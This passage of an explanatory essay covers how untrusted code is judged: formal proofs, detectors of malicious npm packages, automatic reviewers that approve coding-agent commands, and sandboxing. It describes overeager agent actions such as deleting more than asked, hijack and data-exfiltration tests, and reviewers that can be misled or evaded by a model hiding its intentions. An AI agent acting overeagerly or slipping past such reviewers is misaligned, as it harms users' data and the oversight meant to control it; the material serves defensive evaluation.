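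But noninterference wouldn't rule out the backdoor in `may_open`, because the function's answer depends only on the requested locker and the code entered, with or without the third comparison. A proof rules out only the behaviour its specification forbids, so the judge has to know which specification to ask for.

Some larger programs do have specifications this complete. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for the format. This is a much stronger result than proving that the code never crashes, since code could violate the standard by returning the wrong data for one special file without crashing. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. Researchers compared it with the standard interpreter on 1.7 million random programs. The results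 matched 99.95 percent of the time, and the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

They had to make that comparison because Python has no complete official definition to prove anything against. Andrews and Zhang note that in practice "Python" means whatever the standard interpreter does. Most commercial software also lacks a complete official definition, and Keles doubts that a single notion of correctness is possible for something like a user interface.

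A judge can ask for a proof of less than a full specification. Zellic's theorem also restricts what the program may write to its output. A proof that a calculator never opens a network connection would rule out every backdoor that needs one, whatever else the calculator did. Partial proofs work less well for programs that need dangerous abilities to do their job. A remote-login program has to use the network and run commands, so a specification that ruled out a backdoor like XZ's would have to state exactly who may log in and what credentials they must present first.

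An attacker who writes that specification can add an exception for themselves, such as "or `code` equals 7305918264401127" in the specification of `may_open`. The checker would accept a proof that the program meets this specification. But the judge can read the two-line specification, and the exception would be much easier to spot there than in a program of several thousand lines.

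## Deciding whether to install or run it

Most code comes without proof that it is safe, and people usually decide within seconds whether to run it. A programmer installs a package because a tutorial mentions it, or approves an AI agent's command because the last fifty were harmless. Many of these decisions are now automated.

### What happens when someone installs a package

A *package* is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers add to their own programs. The largest public collection of JavaScript packages, npm, holds more than 3.5 million, and anyone can publish there. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detection tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages that they had collected.

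A package can include *install scripts*, commands that npm runs automatically during installation with the user's full privileges. Only about 2 percent of npm packages have such scripts, but 72 percent of the malicious versions used them to attack. In 21 percent, the install script was the whole attack and the package's JavaScript files were clean. Most of the others acted when a program first loaded or used the package. They typically collected information about the machine and sent it to the attacker.

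Installing a package can run its code, so inspecting it after installation may be too late. Users can tell npm to skip install scripts, which blocks attacks that use those scripts but not attacks elsewhere in the package's code. The decision to install also covers the package's dependencies, and an average npm package relies on 79 packages by other people.

### Telling what code can do from what it is for

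Harmless and malicious packages use the same functions. A function that starts a compiler can also start a program that steals passwords. Guo and colleagues trace most differences between the detection tools to how each one handles this overlap.

The tool Packj flags any package that uses a sensitive function. In its static mode it caught 98.7 percent of the malicious versions but also flagged about 86 percent of the harmless packages. GENIE flags a package only on much stronger evidence, such as several pieces of system information being sent to the same web address. Of the packages it flagged, 99.8 percent were malicious, but it caught 46 percent of the malicious ones.

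The two best tools were GuardDog, which uses rules and traces the flow of data, and IntelGuard, which has a language model compare the code with known attacks. A judge can combine them in two ways:

| Reject the package if | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog flags it | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| IntelGuard flags it | 98.2% | 93.8% |
| Either flags it | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| Both flag it | 99.5% | 86.3% |

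GuardDog takes about 2.5 seconds per package, so Guo and colleagues suggest running it on everything and using a language model to check only what it flags. This saves money, but it gives the results in the last row of the table, because the model never checks the packages that GuardDog missed. Someone with several similar packages to choose from can simply reject any that either tool flags.

The way a tool uses its model can matter more than the model. SocketAI, which Guo and colleagues rebuilt from its published description, used the same model as IntelGuard but had a recall of only 44 percent. One reason was that SocketAI had the model challenge its own findings, which led the model to withdraw correct ones.

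### Combining rules, program analysis and a model

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALTOTAL*, describe a system that combines all three methods and works on five programming languages:

1. Rules find every call to a sensitive function, such as one that runs commands, opens a network connection or reads passwords.
2. Program analysis works backwards from each call and collects the code that determines whether the call happens and what data it receives. The result is called a *slice*.
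3. A language model reads the slices and decides whether they look malicious.

Slicing reduced the text the model had to read by 94 percent and cut the cost of checking 2,168 projects from $86.25 to $5.19. It also improved recall by two to six percentage points over giving the model whole files. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* that language models get worse at detecting malicious packages as the packages get larger. Their system uses a small neural network to choose which parts the language model should read.

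| Language | Malicious samples | Harmless samples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3,188 | 3,256 | 95.7% | 96.9% |
| JavaScript | 3,438 | 6,107 | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| PHP | 143 | 143 | 98.5% | 90.2% |
| Go | 80 | 80 | 95.9% | 87.5% |
| Java | 75 | 75 | 97.1% | 88.0% |

Zhao and colleagues then ran the system on about 120,000 GitHub projects with suspicious patterns of popularity, for $338 in total. It flagged 1,553. The researchers checked these by hand, confirming 564 as malicious and rejecting 502 as false alarms. The other 487 were openly labelled as security research tools or malware collections. Precision was therefore 36 percent, or 68 percent if the openly labelled projects count as correct. Both figures are far below the system's precision on the benchmark, mainly because malicious projects were much rarer in this collection. Nobody checked the projects the system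 did not flag, so its recall on this collection is unknown.

The system costs about a third of a cent per project, which is hardly an obstacle. Its speed may be a problem, because the three steps took about 140 seconds per project in the cost test. It also examines only the project's own source code, so it can miss an attack that arrives through another package.

### When the harmful code is somewhere else

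In *Lexo*, Lamprou, Dai and colleagues (2025) built an example package that adds spaces to text until it reaches a certain length, but also fetches code from a web address and runs it. No one can tell from reading the package whether the fetched code is harmful. A reviewer could download that code and examine it, but whoever controls the address could replace it a minute later.

When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini to rewrite the package without any malicious code, the model treated the download as harmless, since many programs fetch things from the web. A judge who knows that the package is meant to add spaces to text has a better reason to refuse it, because that task doesn't require the Internet.

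Lexo avoids the question by writing a replacement for the package, based only on what the original returns:

1. A language model reads each function and proposes inputs that should exercise as much of its code as possible.
2. Lexo runs the original function on these inputs in an isolated environment and records the outputs.
3. A model receives the inputs and outputs, but not the original code, and writes a new function that reproduces them.
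4. Lexo tests the new function on the recorded examples and on the original developers' tests, and discards it if it still fails after a few revisions.

For the padding package, the examples would show that "7" padded to three characters becomes two spaces and a 7. The examples don't include the download, so the new function can match them without one. Lamprou and colleagues tried Lexo on ten packages, most of them from real incidents, and found no malicious code in any of the replacements.

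With GPT-5 mini, Lexo correctly replaced 86 of 147 harmless packages. This took about half an hour and cost less than ten cents per package on average. Another 18 replacements matched all the recorded examples but failed the developers' tests, so about one in six of the 104 that matched the examples was wrong. If a package came without tests, a judge would have little chance of noticing such an error.

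Lexo works only on small, self-contained functions, usually no longer than about 150 lines. It can't replace packages that need to use files, the network or the clock, which include many of the packages that could do the most damage.

Lexo also copies any fault that shows in a function's output. If one of the recorded examples for `read_note` were "customer 3, slot 10", the replacement would also return customer 4's note. With `may_open`, the model that chooses the inputs would see the fixed number in the code and probably try it. Lexo would record that the locker opens, and the replacement would open it for the same number. Lamprou and colleagues acknowledge that Lexo doesn't protect against attacks on return values, unless the attack stays inactive while Lexo is recording.

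### Approving an agent's commands

A *coding agent* is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Until recently, most agents asked the user before doing anything risky. Users approve nearly all of these requests (97 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code), and many eventually turn them off.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that OpenAI released for its agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a particular folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. When it wants to do something outside these limits, a second agent decides whether to allow it, based on what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effects. This reviewer should refuse actions that could cause serious or hard-to-reverse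 harm, such as deleting data, exposing passwords or running untrusted code.

Out of 10,000 actions in an illustrative sample from OpenAI's own use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue.
- After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

Without the reviewer, Codex would have prompted the user for approval 720 times. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1 percent, so it seldom blocks actions that users would allow. OpenAI also halts a task automatically after repeated refusals.

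OpenAI used mostly artificial cases to measure how many dangerous actions the reviewer catches. The reviewer refused 90.3 percent of *overeager* actions, which go beyond what the user wanted, for example by deleting more than they asked. About 10 of every 100 such actions would therefore pass.

How often that matters depends on how common overeager actions are. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 72,000 need review, and one in 1,000 of those is overeager. The reviewer would let through about seven of the 72 overeager actions. If its false-alarm rate were the same as in the sample of approved requests, it would also refuse about 650 acceptable actions.

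Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee. Testers misled it in some cases, and it never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox. They also say it isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Automatic approval compared with people

Anthropic's auto mode has the same purpose. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the first version blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares a later version with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding task, each tester received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command.

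| Who decided | Test | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Artificial attempts to hijack the agent | 0.7% |
| Auto mode, first version | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode, first version | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Planted dangerous commands | 11% |
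| Human testers | The same planted commands | 86.4% |

These figures can't be used to rank the two companies' systems, because the tests were different. The 17 percent comes from only nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They were working on a made-up project with nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own data might be more careful. The decline over time seems more likely to carry over to real work. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome.

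Adding a person to the automatic check would hardly have helped in this test. Auto mode caught 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Someone who sees only a few important requests may do much better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The same command can do different things

Suppose an agent wants to run `make clean`, which programmers use to delete temporary files. The command follows instructions stored in the project, and those instructions could instead delete the source code and its history. An approver who reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

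Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage to the user's files. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. They also built a system called Caper, which works as follows:

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's environment, which has no network connection.
2. It runs the command and records which files changed, which passwords the command read and whether it tried to connect to anything.
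3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with what the user asked for.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

| Basis for the decision | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode's procedure | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
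| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but only because the model also refused most of the harmless commands. With a record of the actual effects, it could tell harmful commands from harmless ones. The decision took about three seconds and the whole task cost about two cents, hardly more than without the record.

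The tasks were designed to defeat anyone who reads only the command, so the gap would be smaller in everyday use. Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode's procedure with an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's, so 62.7 percent isn't the product's error rate. On 682 more varied tasks from another benchmark, harm occurred in 19.7 percent without any approval, 14.8 percent with auto mode's procedure and 6.7 percent with Caper.

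Package installs are especially hard for an approver to judge. Anthropic's default rules let an agent install any package the project already lists. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this offers no protection when an attacker has tampered with one of those packages, as had just happened with the Python package LiteLLM. In a later post, Willison (2026) doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following a package's instructions to install a second, malicious one. He prefers to limit what the agent can reach.

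### What could the code do at worst?

A weak judge often can't tell what code will do, but can run it in a sandbox to limit the harm it could do. The worst possible outcome then depends mainly on the sandbox's settings. For example, code that can read only one folder and has no network connection can't send the user's passwords anywhere, no matter who wrote it or how well they disguised it.

The text-padding package is easy to judge this way, even without knowing what it tries to download. In a sandbox with no network and a disposable folder, the download fails, and the worst the package can do is return the wrong text or ruin the folder.

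However, a sandbox doesn't prevent the program from misusing the access it needs. `may_open` has to be able to open lockers, so any sandbox that lets it work would also let it open them for the secret number. `read_note` needs the whole list of notes and would still show customer 3 a note that belongs to customer 4. A sandbox also doesn't make its output safe to use elsewhere. If an agent writes a program in the sandbox and someone later runs it outside, the sandbox's limits no longer apply.

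Some malicious code activates only in the environment it targets. In 2018, attackers added such code to event-stream, a JavaScript package with millions of downloads a week. According to Lamprou and colleagues, the code acted only inside a particular Bitcoin wallet program connected to the live Bitcoin network, so the package behaved normally in ordinary tests.

If code does nothing harmful during a test run in a sandbox, that is only weak evidence that it is safe, because it may behave differently later. Caper has this weakness, since it tests each command in a single run and neither of its benchmarks included an attacker who adapted to it. A sandbox that stays in place whenever the code runs will still restrict it, however long the code waits before acting. But even in a sandbox, a wallet program needs access to both the user's keys and the network, which is the access the attackers wanted.

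The sandbox is also part of the trusted base, as the eBPF verifier is for programs in the Linux kernel. A flaw or careless setting in the sandbox can let the code escape. Careless settings are common because strict ones are inconvenient. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but hard to maintain, since each new ability must be configured separately. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff had allowed Codex to run any command starting with "python" outside the sandbox, which permits almost anything.

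### Harm, reversibility and delay

The same code may deserve a quick approval in one place and a long review in another. A further check is worth making if:

chance the code is harmful × share of harmful code the check catches × loss if it runs > cost of the check and the delay

Suppose one package in 10,000 is malicious, and a ten-minute check catches 90 percent of those. If the worst possible loss is ten hours of work, the check saves about three seconds on average, so it isn't worth doing. If the package could leak customer data, a loss equivalent to 50,000 hours of work, the check saves four and a half hours on average. A sandbox that reduces the worst possible loss from 50,000 hours to ten makes the check unnecessary.

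The chance that the code is harmful is usually the hardest thing to estimate, especially if someone may be targeting the judge. The possible loss is easier to estimate because it depends on what the machine holds and who relies on it. A judge who is unsure how likely harm is can still make a sensible decision by reducing the possible loss.

The loss depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the damage. When Anthropic graded the harm in real sessions from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Backups can reduce many deletions to a short delay, but nobody can take back a password once an attacker has it. Wu and colleagues saw this limit with YoloFS, which shows the agent the files a command has changed and lets it undo the changes. On the 682 varied tasks, 21.2 percent still ended in harm, slightly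 more than with no approval at all.

| Situation | Worst likely outcome | Can it be undone? | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New package in a sandbox with no network or private data | A ruined test folder | Yes | Run it after a quick scan |
| The same package on a laptop that holds passwords | Stolen passwords | No | Skip install scripts, and refuse it if any scanner objects |
| An agent deletes files in a project with a recent backup | A few hours' lost work | Mostly | Automatic approval |
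| An agent changes a live customer database | Lost or exposed records | Often not | A person reviews the change, after making a backup |

Delay also takes up users' time, and they may switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting them. Waiting to install an update can reduce risk or increase it. Anyone who waited six weeks before installing new releases would have avoided the XZ Utils backdoor, because it was discovered within that time. But many updates repair vulnerabilities, and attackers can use a published repair to find the original flaw. For a program that handles data from strangers on the Internet, six weeks without the repair may be riskier than the small chance of a malicious update. Waiting usually adds little risk for a program that never handles outside data.
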